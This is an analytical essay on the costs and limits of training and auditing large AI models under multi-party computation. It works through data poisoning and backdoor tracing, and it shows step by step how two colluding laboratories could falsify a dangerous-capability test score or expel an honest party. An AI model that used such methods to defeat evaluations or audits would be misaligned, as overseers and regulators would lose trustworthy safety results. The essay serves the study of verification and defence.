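| Queries, keys and values for attention | 18,432 | 16,384 |
| Output of attention | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Feed-forward block, expansion (two matrices) | 106,496 | 16,384 |
| Feed-forward block, contraction | 16,384 | 53,248 |
| Total | 157,696 | 102,400 |

Over 126 layers, this comes to 32.8 million dot products per token. The backward pass also produces one gradient for each of the 405 billion weights, but only once per step, because the providers can sum over the whole batch before sending anything. With batches of 16 million tokens, these gradients add less than 0.1% to the total.

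Tetrad sends five ring elements of 8 bytes per dot product, however long it is. The total follows directly:

- 32.8 million dot products × 40 bytes = 1.3 GB per token
- 1.3 GB × 15.6 trillion tokens = 2 × 10²² bytes
- 2 × 10¹³ GB × $0.08 = $1.6 trillion

At the $0.16 per gigabyte that the VGG16 costs imply, the total is $3.3 trillion. Each token costs between 10 and 21 cents.

The four providers would have to exchange 2.6 million gigabytes per second to finish the run in ninety days. If the traffic were spread evenly, each pair of providers would need about 70,000 connections of 25 Gbit/s between them. The run would take more than a million years over the connections that Koti and colleagues used.

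For VGG16, the same method gives about 8 GB per iteration, made up of 2.4 GB for the outputs and gradients of 128 images and 5.5 GB for one gradient per weight. Koti and colleagues measured 22 to 30 GB, so the method accounts for about a third of the communication in a network that uses only ReLUs and max-pooling between its matrix products. The operations between matrix products in a transformer require more communication than these.

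### Attention, softmax and the missing digits

The next table estimates the largest items that the lower bound omits. It assumes texts of 8,192 tokens and 128 attention heads per layer, as in most of Llama's training. For each token, each head separately computes an attention score for every earlier token. That is an average of 4,096 scores per token in each head, or 66 million per token over all heads and layers.

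| Operation | Number per token | Communication per token |
|---|---|---|
| Products with weight matrices (the lower bound) | 33 million | 1.3 GB |
| Attention scores and their gradients | 132 million | 5.3 GB |
| Activation functions | 6.7 million | about 6.5 GB |
| Exponentials in softmax | 66 million | about 135 GB |

The figure for exponentials is based on Keller and Sun's semi-honest protocol with three parties. The figure for activation functions is based on measurements by Xie and colleagues, which come to about a kilobyte per activation for each of two semi-honest parties. Both figures come from weaker security models, and the functions differ slightly from Llama's, so the figures show only the order of magnitude. Even so, softmax alone would multiply the communication by about a hundred.

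Anyone running such a program would change it first. Replacing the exponentials with ReLUs, as Koti and colleagues do at the end of their networks, would reduce the last row to between 5 and 6 GB, using Keller and Sun's figure for a comparison. *SecP-Tuning* uses an approximation of attention that scales linearly with the length of the text. Either change produces a different model from the one the laboratory intended to train, and someone would first have to show that the new model works as well at this scale.

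Truncation is another problem, because Tetrad's shortcut for it fails when a mask overflows. Xie and colleagues use a related shortcut and estimate its probability of failure as |x| · 2²ᶠ / 2⁶³, where x is the value and f is the number of bits after the binary point. With Tetrad's 13 bits and values around 1, the probability is one in 137 billion. A single step of the Llama run needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ truncations, so at that rate it would contain nearly 4,000 failures.

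In VeilTune, the parties discard steps that contain a failure, which they can recognise by their enormous gradients. They run this test on shared values so that neither party learns which steps were dropped. The test removed about 10% of steps on short film reviews and half on restaurant and shop reviews averaging 100 tokens. Discarding these steps hardly affected accuracy, but keeping them ruined training. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing. In a run where every step contains thousands of failures, discarding the failed steps would leave none. The providers would instead need an exact method of truncation, which would add communication to every dot product.

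### Waiting for messages

Unlimited bandwidth would not remove the delay. The providers can send the messages for all tokens in a batch together, so the number of rounds depends on the network's depth, not its width or the batch size. VeilTune needs 1,208 rounds for a step through eight layers, excluding the optimiser. At that rate, 126 layers would take about 19,000 rounds.

A message takes about 31 milliseconds each way between South Asia and South-East Asia, the fastest connection in the Tetrad tests. At that speed, each training step would spend ten minutes waiting for messages. The run has about 975,000 steps at 16 million tokens per batch, and they have to run one after another, so the waiting alone would take 18 years.

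Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues measured delays of 0.4 to 1 millisecond within a single city. At those delays, the same rounds would take 40 to 100 days. Tetrad's rounds would differ from VeilTune's, but probably not enough to make an intercontinental run feasible. The four providers would have to put their machines close together, which would make them easier to connect but expose them all to the same government, power grid and physical intruder.

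### What would lower the price

Google charges its cloud customers $0.08 per gigabyte. Providers that laid their own fibre between neighbouring buildings would pay much less. For the lower bound to fall to $1 billion, they would have to pay about 0.005 cents per gigabyte, roughly 1/1,600 of Google's price.

Using 32-bit ring elements instead of 64-bit ones would help the providers by at most a factor of two. It would also make accurate training difficult, since the products of Keller and Sun's 31-bit values would not fit in 32 bits.

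Many recent language models use only a part of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed for ordinary training. The choice of weights depends on the data, so under MPC the providers must either compute every part and select the right result in secret, which would make the saving smaller, or reveal which part each token used, which would give up some secrecy.

The number of tokens affects the cost most because the cost is proportional to it. Under the lower bound, fine-tuning all of Llama's weights would cost $105 million to $210 million on a billion tokens and $1 million to $2 million on ten million tokens. Softmax and the other omitted operations would add to the cost, though short texts keep the number of attention scores down. A government or large company with a strong reason to verify a fine-tuning run of this size could conceivably pay for it.

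Training only an adapter on top of public weights, as in VeilTune, would remove the overhead of most matrix products, although the providers would still have to truncate the results. This doesn't help a laboratory that wants to keep its base model secret.

### If the network were free

Even ignoring communication and delay, the protocols would require much more arithmetic than ordinary training. Ordinary training takes about three multiplications per weight per token, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, which comes to 1.9 × 10²⁵ for Llama. The four providers together would do 12 times as many local multiplications with Quad and 30 times as many with Tetrad.

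These multiplications also take longer than ordinary ones. AI chips get their speed from circuits for short numbers, typically 16-bit or 8-bit, while the protocols need exact 64-bit results. A chip can compute a 64-bit product by splitting each number into eight 8-bit pieces and multiplying the pieces in pairs. The providers keep only the lowest 64 bits of the product, so 36 of the 64 pairs are enough. One multiplication in the original program therefore becomes 432 small ones with Quad and 1,080 with Tetrad.

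If the chips do 8-bit multiplications twice as fast as the 16-bit ones in ordinary training, the run needs 216 times as much chip time with Quad and 540 times as much with Tetrad. For illustration, a run that costs $100 million in the clear would cost about $22 billion with Quad or $54 billion with Tetrad. These figures leave out the additions, hashes and random numbers, and all the computation between the matrix products.

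Memory use grows as well. Each provider stores three 64-bit pieces for every weight, or 24 bytes, whereas an ordinary run can compute with 2. Llama's weights would take up 9.7 terabytes per provider, not counting the optimiser's values and the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

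## Arc: holding the parties to the data they committed to

Suppose several banks have four providers train a fraud detector, and one bank has relabelled a few hundred of its fraudulent transactions as legitimate. The bank shares these records correctly, all the hashes match, and every provider follows the program, so the run passes every check. But the model fails to detect that kind of fraud.

The protocol has still worked correctly. *SafeNet* (2022), a paper on poisoned data in MPC training, defines correctness to mean that no group of up to t colluding parties can change the output of the agreed function.

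*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of poisoning. An attacker may want to lower a model's overall accuracy or change its answers for a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Stealthy attacks can succeed with less than 1% of the training data. The usual defences search the data for suspicious examples, which is difficult when nobody may look at the data.

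### Three phases and a receipt

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that records which data each owner supplied so that others can investigate later. Arc is not designed to recognise bad data during training. Besides the data owners and computing parties, it involves model owners, who receive the finished model, and clients, who query it.

Training under MPC proceeds as follows:

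1. Each data owner sends the computing parties a commitment to its dataset and secret-shares the dataset itself. The parties check that the two match.
2. The computing parties jointly draw the random numbers for the run, train the model, and commit to both. If one party could choose these numbers, it could manipulate the model through the order of the examples alone.
3. The computing parties jointly sign the list of commitments. Each data owner confirms that its own commitment is on the list and signs as well.
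4. The model owners receive the model, check it against its commitment, and keep the commitments and signatures as a receipt.

When a client later asks for a prediction, the model owner shares the model again, and the computing parties check it against the training receipt. The client gets the answer and an extended receipt that also covers the query and the answer.

If the answer looks wrong, the client can request an audit. The data owners and the model owner must then resubmit their original inputs. The auditing parties check these against the receipt and run an agreed audit function on the shared data. An owner that supplies a cleaned-up dataset fails the check, and its signature on the receipt shows the auditors who is responsible. Lycklama and colleagues require only security with abort for training, but for audits they require a protocol that identifies whoever causes an abort, because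 a party with something to hide could otherwise block every audit without consequences.

Arc thus provides the link to previously committed data that the training protocols lack. But the audit depends on the owners still having their data. Rose and colleagues point out that by then owners may be unavailable, or privacy law may have required them to delete the data.

### Why the parties don't simply hash the data

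A data owner can hash a large file in seconds. The computing parties have only pieces of the file, so to confirm that the pieces match the hash, they would have to recompute it under MPC. Hash functions use long chains of non-linear operations, which require communication under MPC. Wang and colleagues, who developed SecDVA, count 22,573 gates in 1,607 successive layers for one SHA-256 computation. The amount of communication grows with the number of gates, and the number of rounds grows with the number of layers. Each computation covers 64 bytes, or eight ring elements, so a 32-megabyte dataset needs about half a million computations and more than 11 billion gates.

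Arc's check avoids recomputing the commitment. It treats the dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose the data are 3, 1 and 4, and the parties calculate modulo 101. The polynomial is

g(z) = 3z + z² + 4z³

The owner commits to g. To show that the shared data are the same, the owner and the computing parties do the following:

1. The owner picks a random mask, say 50, commits to it, and shares it.
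2. The parties draw a random point, say 5.
3. They compute 50 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 25 + 4 × 125 = 590 on their shares and open the result, which is 85 modulo 101.
4. The owner proves that the committed polynomial and the committed mask also add up to 85 at this point.

If the owner had shared 3, 2 and 4 instead, the parties would have opened 9, and the owner could not have proved that its commitments give 9. Two different polynomials of this form with d coefficients agree at no more than d points. The real modulus has about 250 bits, so a random point will practically never be one where they agree. The mask keeps the opened number from revealing anything about the data.

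The powers of 5 are public, so each party can compute the sum in step 3 on its own shares, and the parties need to exchange messages only to open the result. For step 4, Lycklama and colleagues use KZG, a commitment scheme whose commitments and proofs stay the same size however large the dataset is. KZG needs a one-time setup based on a secret number. Anyone who knew that number could prove false values, so parties that distrust one another would have to generate the setup jointly.

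Training uses 64-bit numbers, so for the check the parties also have to convert every value to the larger modulus by splitting it into shared bits and reassembling it. In the tests with predictions, this conversion accounted for 35 to 66% of the overhead.

### What the commitments cost

Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc with three computing parties, using the three-party protocol from *Fantastic Four* for active security. They compared their check with SHA-3 hashing and with the method of an earlier system, Cerebro, which makes a separate Pedersen commitment for every number. The extended version of the paper gives the following times for active security on a local network, with training times extrapolated from a small part of each run.

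| Model | Weights | Training | Added by Arc | Added by SHA-3 | Added by Pedersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 14.7 minutes | 14.4 seconds | 16.8 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| LeNet | 431,000 | 14.6 hours | 3.9 minutes | 5.6 hours | 22.6 hours |
| AlexNet | 3.9 million | 5.3 days | 13.3 minutes | 19.1 hours | 1.3 weeks |
| BERT (fine-tuning) | 85 million | 4.2 weeks | 28.9 minutes | 2.9 days | 38.2 weeks |

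Arc adds 1.6% to the training time of the smallest model and less than 0.1% to that of BERT, a language model. Hashing more than doubles the time for the smallest model but adds only about 10% for BERT. Lycklama and colleagues call the overhead of hashing negligible compared with training under MPC. They emphasize that Arc's check is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives, but this speedup makes less difference to a large training run than readers might expect.

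The BERT run covers 2,500 examples of 128 tokens each, or 320,000 tokens. With semi-honest security it would take 5.4 days, so active security makes it more than five times as long. Lycklama and colleagues gave no estimate for BERT training with active security over a wide-area network, because they considered it beyond the state of the art.

The choice of check matters more for predictions, which take far less time than training. On a simulated wide-area network, hashing added over thirty hours to a single AlexNet prediction. Arc's check took between a few seconds and a few minutes across the tests, still at least ten times as long as the prediction. A client's receipt is 720 bytes plus signatures, compared with 11 gigabytes for BERT under Pedersen commitments.

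SecDVA has a faster check for a seller who commits to a dataset before a buyer assesses its value. The seller publishes the dataset under a random mask, along with a short commitment to the random numbers used in the mask. The seller then has to prove something about only those numbers, and the parties can convert the result into shares of the data without further messages. Wang and colleagues report 2.09 milliseconds for 32 megabytes, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier system based on SHA-256.

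That time cannot include sending the masked data, which would take at least 26 milliseconds on the test's 10 Gbit/s network. The masked data are also as long as the dataset, so this commitment is much less convenient than Arc's to keep for an audit years later. The earlier system checks only a sample of the data, and its check has a 1% chance of failing. Either way, checking the input adds little to SecDVA's assessment, which took 6,674 GB of communication for ViT-Tiny, a small image model.

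### Poisoned data with a valid commitment

A seller in SecDVA cannot offer one dataset for assessment and deliver another, but it can commit to a poisoned dataset from the start, and so can a data owner in Arc. Some checks are possible before training. Lycklama and colleagues mention Holmes, which tests the statistical distribution of the data. It can catch a dataset that is unusual overall, but a few hundred relabelled transactions may not change the distribution enough to be detected.

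Arc's audits can help trace a suspicious prediction back to the poisoned data afterwards. One audit function uses a method called Camel, which partly undoes the effect of each owner's data on the model, one owner at a time. If the prediction weakens, that owner's data probably caused it. Rose and colleagues found that attackers can defeat this by spreading the poison over several datasets. If two owners supply the same poisoned examples, undoing the effect of either one's data leaves the other's in place, so neither looks responsible.

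Rose and colleagues' method, UTrace, compares gradients. A poisoned example has to push the weights towards the wrong answer, so its gradient should resemble the gradient for the suspicious prediction. UTrace scores each owner by that owner's most relevant examples. It stores compressed gradients during training, so the owners don't have to be present later. The researchers tested it against ten attacks. They focus on keeping false accusations rare, because an accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent owner.

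These methods start from a wrong answer that somebody has noticed, so an auditor cannot use them to trace a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared in a query.

### Securing only the addition

A much cheaper design keeps ordinary data parallelism. Each provider computes a gradient in the clear on its own data and secret-shares it, and the providers use MPC only to add the gradients. With Tetrad's form of sharing, the providers send 13 ring elements per weight, nine to share the four gradients and four to open the sum. For the Llama run, this is 42 terabytes per step, about 500 times less than the lower bound for full MPC. At Google's prices, the run's communication would cost about $3 billion instead of $1.6 trillion, or less than $7 million if the providers combined their updates only once every 500 steps.

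The protocol then guarantees that the gradients are added correctly, but not that the gradients themselves are correct. Suppose three honest providers supply 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 for some weight, and the fourth supplies −5. The protocol correctly returns −4.94. Commitments to the training data don't help, because the protocol doesn't check that a provider computed its gradient from that data. A saboteur can therefore submit whatever gradient moves the weights in the direction it wants, whereas under full MPC it would have to find training examples that have that effect.

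The usual remedy is to reject gradients that are too large. It comes from federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and a server combines the results. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), each device proves, without revealing its update, that every number in the update is below one limit and that the length of the whole vector is below another. A cheating device can still misreport its update, but only within these limits. *NOMAI* (2026), which has committees of users validate gradients, likewise defines a correct gradient as one that passes the test.

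Such limits work well against attackers who multiply a malicious update so that it outweighs the others. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which a limit set at the 90th percentile of honest updates stopped almost all such attacks. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks get around these limits. With a limit of 0.05, the fourth provider in the example could still supply −0.05 and reduce the sum from 0.06 to 0.01, and it could do this at every step. It could also submit zeros to avoid the work, or train on forbidden data, which produces gradients of normal size.

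One cheating provider among four also has more influence than one cheating device among thousands. Ma and colleagues chose their parameters for at most 5% corrupt participants, but one corrupt provider in four makes 25%.

Large models also make the checks slow. For a vector of about 16,000 numbers, the two proofs take nearly eight seconds on one processor thread. At that rate, a gradient for Llama's 405 billion weights would take one thread more than six years. Ma and colleagues say large language models are outside their system's scope.

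Four providers could check the length of a gradient on its shares instead. The squared length is the dot product of the gradient with itself, which takes only five ring elements of communication in Tetrad. This check alone would not be safe because large numbers can wrap around to zero. Tetrad stores a gradient entry of 524,288 as 2³², for example, and its square, 2⁶⁴, counts as zero. The providers would also have to check the range of every entry. At the 668 bits that Keller and Sun measured for a semi-honest comparison, one comparison per entry would take 135 terabytes per step, three times as much as the addition. The providers would need separate evidence, such as hardware attestation, to establish where a gradient came from.

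### Acceptable programs and other models

Arc doesn't check whether the learning algorithm is acceptable. The parties can read the program before agreeing to it, but if they agree to one that breaks a legal limit or trains the model to deceive its users, the protocol will run it as reliably as any other. Somebody has to judge the program beforehand, and it is hard to tell from the code for training a neural network how the trained model will behave.

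Arc also covers only models that the parties know about, and Lycklama and colleagues assume that the parties learn which models exist through some other channel. If a model owner kept training the weights in private, the weights would no longer match the commitment, and a client who insisted on a receipt would notice. But a company that used the altered model only internally, or trained a different one from scratch in another data centre, would never have to show anyone a receipt.

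## When the four parties are competing AI laboratories

Suppose four rival AI laboratories, numbered 1 to 4, each run one server and train a model together. They have agreed with their governments to use only an approved dataset and to open the weights only if the model scores 40 or less on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. They run this test on the shared weights before anyone has seen them. The protocols guarantee all of this if at most one laboratory cheats.

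### What two colluding laboratories can do

Suppose the model scores 42, and the laboratories hold this score as four pieces: 17, 58, 91 and 76. Laboratory 1 has every piece except the first, laboratory 2 every piece except the second, and so on. Laboratory 3 lacks only the 91 and laboratory 4 lacks only the 76, so together they have all four pieces and can recover the score. They can recover the training data and the weights in the same way.

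They can also change the score. Suppose the score is the result of a final multiplication, in which laboratories 3 and 4 jointly send laboratory 1 a number that becomes part of the second piece. The two know both factors, so they can work out beforehand that the score should be 42. The correct number to send is 65, but laboratory 3 sends 61 and laboratory 4 sends the hash of 61. The hash matches, so laboratory 1 accepts the number.

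| Laboratory | Correct pieces | Pieces after the false message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58, 91, 76 | 54, 91, 76 |
| 2 | 17, 91, 76 | 17, 91, 76 |
| 3 | 17, 58, 76 | 17, 54, 76 |
| 4 | 17, 58, 91 | 17, 54, 91 |

The pieces now add up to 238, so the laboratories open a score of 38 and the model passes. All copies of each piece agree. When laboratory 2 asks for the second piece, even laboratory 1, which is honest, gives it the false value 54.

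The loss of privacy makes the loss of integrity worse. A lab cheating alone can add an error to a number without knowing what the number is, but two colluding labs know the number, so they can replace any weight or test result with exactly the value they want.

In Fantastic Four, each of the six possible pairs of laboratories sends one message in every multiplication that nobody else can check. Any pair can therefore cheat in this way. The roles in Tetrad differ, but all six pairs can falsify a product there too:

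| Colluding pair | False step | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | They give P3 a false masked product | Their value and hash match |
| P3 with P1 or P2 | P1 or P2 sends the other a false number | P3 sends the hash of the false total |
| P0 with P1 or P2 | P1 or P2 sends the other a false number | P0 gave P3 a value of w with the same error |
| P0 and P3 | They share a false r | Their value and hash match |

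The pairs that include P0 have to choose the size of the error during preprocessing, before they see the data. The robust variant's test of w doesn't stop them, because P0's partner also reports the half of w that would expose the error.

Providers can collude with very little communication. In Tetrad, P3 lacks only the third mask piece of each value, and the other three providers generate that piece from a key they share. One engineer at any of the three could copy this key, typically 16 bytes long, and give it to P3, which could then read the entire run. The engineer's employer would count as corrupt even if its management did not know about the leak.

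Two colluding laboratories can also use the fault-handling procedure to remove an honest one. Laboratories 3 and 4 send laboratory 1 a number and a hash that don't match. Laboratory 1 reports the conflict, and both deny having sent what it received. Fantastic Four allows for at most one dishonest party, so under its rules the two denials count as proof that laboratory 1 is lying. The others exclude it and switch to a semi-honest protocol, with laboratory 2 as the only honest party left.

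### Would rivals collude?

Two rivals have little to gain from stealing a third laboratory's secrets together. Both would get the same data, so neither would gain an advantage over the other. If they pooled all their pieces, each would also see the other's data. Each would have evidence of the other's fraud. A laboratory that received such a proposal might do better to report it. AI laboratories do compete. For example, OpenAI boasted to its shareholders in April 2026 that it had far more access to compute than Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026).

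Cheating on the test, by contrast, would harm none of the four. If the model scores 42, all of them lose months of work and a great deal of money, which a false score of 38 would save. Laboratories 1 and 2 would have no reason to look for the fraud and might well join in. The assumption that only one laboratory cheats is therefore fairly credible when the laboratories are protecting their secrets from one another, but much less so when they all want to satisfy the same inspector. The second case is the important one for an agreement that limits the model.

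Two laboratories may also be corrupt without having planned anything together. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the probability that at least two of the four are corrupt is 1.4%. With a 10% chance each, that probability is 5.2%, and with 20% it is 18%. These figures are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Adding a 3% chance of a single event that corrupts two laboratories at once, such as a secret government order, raises the 1.4% to 4.4%.

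### Commercial ties in 2026

The large AI companies are far from independent. If the four laboratories are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, at least three of the six pairs have documented ties.

Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing capacity. Dean Baker (2026) writes in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested another $10 billion in Anthropic in 2026 and has committed to buying more shares after Anthropic goes public. Axios reported in April that Google will also provide Anthropic with five gigawatts of capacity.

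xAI belongs to SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the contract in SpaceX's prospectus. It covers two clusters of data centres and runs until May 2029, at $1.25 billion a month.

Anthropic and OpenAI have suppliers in common. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by a website that tracks supply contracts, lists $248 billion in orders from the two laboratories to Amazon and names Microsoft as a supplier of both. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025).

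Investment alone gives these companies limited control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest can elect most of the board. Google therefore can't simply order Anthropic to hand over its pieces, though a company that depends on a supplier for computing capacity may still find it hard to refuse that supplier's request.

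Hosting is a more direct problem, because whoever operates a data centre can usually read the memory of its machines unless special hardware prevents this. If Anthropic ran its server in a SpaceX data centre, SpaceX could obtain Anthropic's pieces as well as xAI's without Anthropic's agreement or knowledge, and the two sets together are enough to read everything. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. If Anthropic and OpenAI both put their servers in Amazon data centres, Amazon could read the whole run without being one of the four parties. The laboratories would need separate buildings, operators and staff for the joint run, and probably separately written software too, since one flaw in a shared program could expose all four servers.

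An inspector could not rely on public filings to find such ties. In *Adding it Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Twelve of them appeared in the prospectus and eight in the partners' filings, including four that appeared in both. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Less is known about OpenAI, which has no public filing of its own, according to AIStockWire.

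The four companies also share risks unrelated to contracts. All four are American, so the same government could pressure them all. They would also protect their private channels with similar cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies reported that each had found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect the standard methods behind these channels.

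### Intruders and refreshed pieces

An intruder can collect all four numbers by breaking into two laboratories at different times. Suppose it breaks into laboratory 4 in the first week, copies 17, 58 and 91, and leaves. In the fifth week it breaks into laboratory 3 and finds the missing 76. Koti and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes static corruption.

The laboratories can protect themselves by refreshing the pieces at regular intervals, a technique called proactive secret sharing. They draw four random numbers that add up to zero modulo 100, say 12, 40, 33 and 15, and add a different one to each piece. The new pieces are 29, 98, 24 and 91, which still add up to 42 modulo 100. When the intruder reaches laboratory 3, it finds 29, 98 and 91. It now has three pieces from before the refresh and three from after, but cannot combine them to get the secret.

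The refresh needs almost no communication, since the laboratories can generate the four numbers from a common key. But an intruder who copied that key in the first week can also generate the numbers and undo the refresh. The laboratories therefore have to agree on new keys for each refresh, over connections whose own keys they have replaced, and then delete the old pieces. An intruder who is inside a laboratory during the refresh learns the four numbers, and so counts as present both before and after it.

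Suppose the laboratories keep the weights in shared form for a year. Each has a 1% chance of an intrusion every month, and the intruder leaves at the end of the month. Without refreshing, the probability that intruders collect pieces from two laboratories is 6.6%. With a refresh every month, it is 0.7%.

Refreshing doesn't help against two laboratories that collude, because they can exchange their pieces after every refresh. It also doesn't make the fault-handling rules safe against an intruder who moves between servers. In Fantastic Four, the parties drop their protection against cheating once they identify the cheating party, so an intruder who then enters another server can falsify the results.

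### Protocols that need only one honest laboratory

The laboratories could choose a protocol that doesn't require an honest majority. The best-known family of these protocols, SPDZ, remains secure even if all but one of the parties are corrupt, but it offers only security with abort, as Veldhuizen, Spini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness*. With SPDZ, laboratory 1 wouldn't have to trust anyone else. The false 61 would fail its authentication check even if the other three laboratories vouched for it.

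In Keller and Sun's tests, training was hundreds of times slower without the assumption of an honest majority, even with parties that followed the protocol. Any laboratory could also stop the run, or take the finished weights and leave the others without them.

Better engineering can't fully remove this last problem. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that parties cannot toss a fair coin over a network if half of them may be faulty. In one obvious two-party method, party A commits to a random bit, B announces its own, and A opens its commitment. The coin is heads if the bits are equal. A learns the result first, so if it wants heads and sees tails, it can stop answering. B then has to toss a coin alone, and A gets heads with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2.

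More rounds reduce this advantage, but they can't make it negligible. Cleve's argument runs as follows:

1. At every point in the protocol, each party has a fallback result that it would use if the other went silent.
2. Before the first message, the two fallback results are independent, so if both are fair, they agree only half the time.
3. After the last message, they must agree.
4. The agreement therefore has to increase somewhere in between. A party that looks at its own fallback result at that point, and decides accordingly whether to stop, can push the other's result in one direction.

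Cleve averages over all the points at which a party could stop and shows that, if honest parties always agree, some strategy shifts the result by at least 1/(8r + 2), where r is the number of rounds. For 100 rounds, this is about 0.12 percentage points.

Cleve extends the result to more parties by dividing them into two halves and treating each half as one party. Two colluding laboratories out of four are therefore enough to prevent a fair coin toss. Chung, Guo and colleagues note in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that the impossibility holds even if the corrupt parties only stop early and never send a false message. The impossibility also rules out a general method for fair computation, because laboratories that could compute every function fairly could toss a fair coin by each contributing a random bit and computing whether the sum is even.

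*Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) offers a partial way around the theorem. It achieves fairness with all but one party corrupt by letting the protocol depend on how much time the adversary has for computing. A simple version of the idea would be to encrypt the weights with a 128-bit key and release the key one bit at a time. If laboratory 4 stops after getting the 81st bit, it has 2⁴⁷ keys left to try, while the others, with 80 bits, have 2⁴⁸. They can all find the key, and laboratory 4 needs half as long as the others if their computers are equally fast. But competing laboratories don't have equal compute, and one with ten times as many chips would finish far ahead of the rest even without cheating.

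### Adding a regulator or a foreign agency

A government agency could run one of the four servers in place of a laboratory. This would reduce the number of pairs of laboratories that could collude from six to three, but any one of those pairs could still break the protocol's security.

The agency would also need a lot of hardware. The role of P3 in Tetrad would suit it best, because P3 carries out the main check and does only five of the 30 local multiplications that the four providers perform for each secure multiplication. For the Llama 3.1 run, P3's share of the $54 billion in chip time would be about $9 billion.

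A treaty between two states has a more basic problem. Suppose the United States and China each supply two of the four servers. If either state can direct its own companies, it controls two servers and can read and falsify everything. A three-to-one split gives one state three servers, so no division between two states satisfies the assumption that at most one party cheats. That assumption requires four organisations that don't answer to one another or to a common superior, so neutral countries would have to run at least two of the servers. Otherwise the two states are in effect running a two-party protocol, which has higher overhead and doesn't guarantee fairness in general.

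An agency could join as a fifth party. A five-party protocol with an honest majority can tolerate two cheaters, so laboratories 3 and 4 could no longer cheat successfully by themselves. But replicated sharing then needs a separate piece for each pair that might collude, ten in all, so a product of two shared values has 100 terms instead of 16.

The agency could also play a smaller part, as the third party in Wang and colleagues' *Robust and Verifiable MPC*. The paper combines a protocol for a dishonest majority with a third party that follows the rules. Each laboratory's server would hold commitments to the other servers' shares and encrypted copies of them, and the agency would keep the decryption keys. If laboratory 1 accuses laboratory 4 of sending a false value, the agency checks the accusation against the commitment. If the accusation is true, the agency publishes laboratory 4's key,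 and the other laboratories recover the missing share and continue without a restart. If laboratory 4 refuses to release its share of the output, the agency can help an honest laboratory reconstruct it, which makes the protocol fair despite Cleve's theorem.

With four laboratories, this protocol can finish the run even if two are corrupt. It can't if three are corrupt, because the one honest laboratory would then have every share and could read the secret inputs. The laboratories have to trust the agency completely, since it could give all its keys to a favoured laboratory. Governments that don't trust each other would therefore find it as hard to agree on an agency as to agree on servers. The third party could be housed in the neutral, jointly supervised data centre that Harack proposes.

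### Letting outsiders check the result

A laboratory that is not corrupt may still keep quiet about cheating that benefits it, so an inspector would like a check that doesn't depend on any of the four. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extends SPDZ so that anyone with the transcript can check the output, even if all the servers are corrupt.

This requires commitments that outsiders can do arithmetic on. From commitments to 3 and 5, for example, anyone can derive a commitment to 8 without learning either number. Multiplication uses Beaver triples. In the earlier example, the parties multiplied 3 by 5 using the triple 4, 6 and 24, and revealed 7 and 11. The auditor has commitments to the triple and finds 7 and 11 in the transcript, so it can repeat the calculation on the commitments and obtain a commitment to 15. If the parties announce 16,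 they cannot open the commitment to that value. The same check would catch them if they reported a score of 42 as 38. The auditor also needs evidence that the triple was correct and that the commitments to the inputs refer to the approved data.

Baum, Damgård and Orlandi estimate that the main phase takes about twice as much work as SPDZ, which is already far too slow for a large training run. In the basic method, the auditor repeats the calculation on commitments. Each operation on a commitment takes much longer than the same operation on an ordinary number, so auditing a training run could take more computing than the training itself. An audit also doesn't restore privacy if all the servers collude. The auditor can confirm that the result is correct, but the servers have already read the data.

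Auditing only the test would be more practical. A thousand questions of 500 tokens each come to half a million tokens, about one thirty-millionth of Llama's training data. The laboratories could commit to the finished weights and run the test with a publicly auditable protocol. Laboratories 3 and 4 then couldn't falsify the score. They could still have tampered with the training, though, for example by adjusting the weights so that the model fails the test questions but keeps the dangerous knowledge.

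### Making cheating a bad bet

Companies may be willing to cheat but unwilling to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines security against such parties. A covert adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way, but the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with at least a specified probability, called the deterrence factor.

Aumann and Lindell give a protocol for two parties based on garbled circuits, the encrypted programs that Tetrad uses for division. One party prepares several copies of the circuit, and the other has all but one opened at random to check them. With three copies, a single false one escapes this inspection a third of the time. The parties also split each input bit into random parts to stop another form of cheating. With three copies and three parts, the deterrence factor is

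(1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/4) = 1/2

With ten of each, it is about 9/10. The protocol costs only a constant factor more than a semi-honest one.

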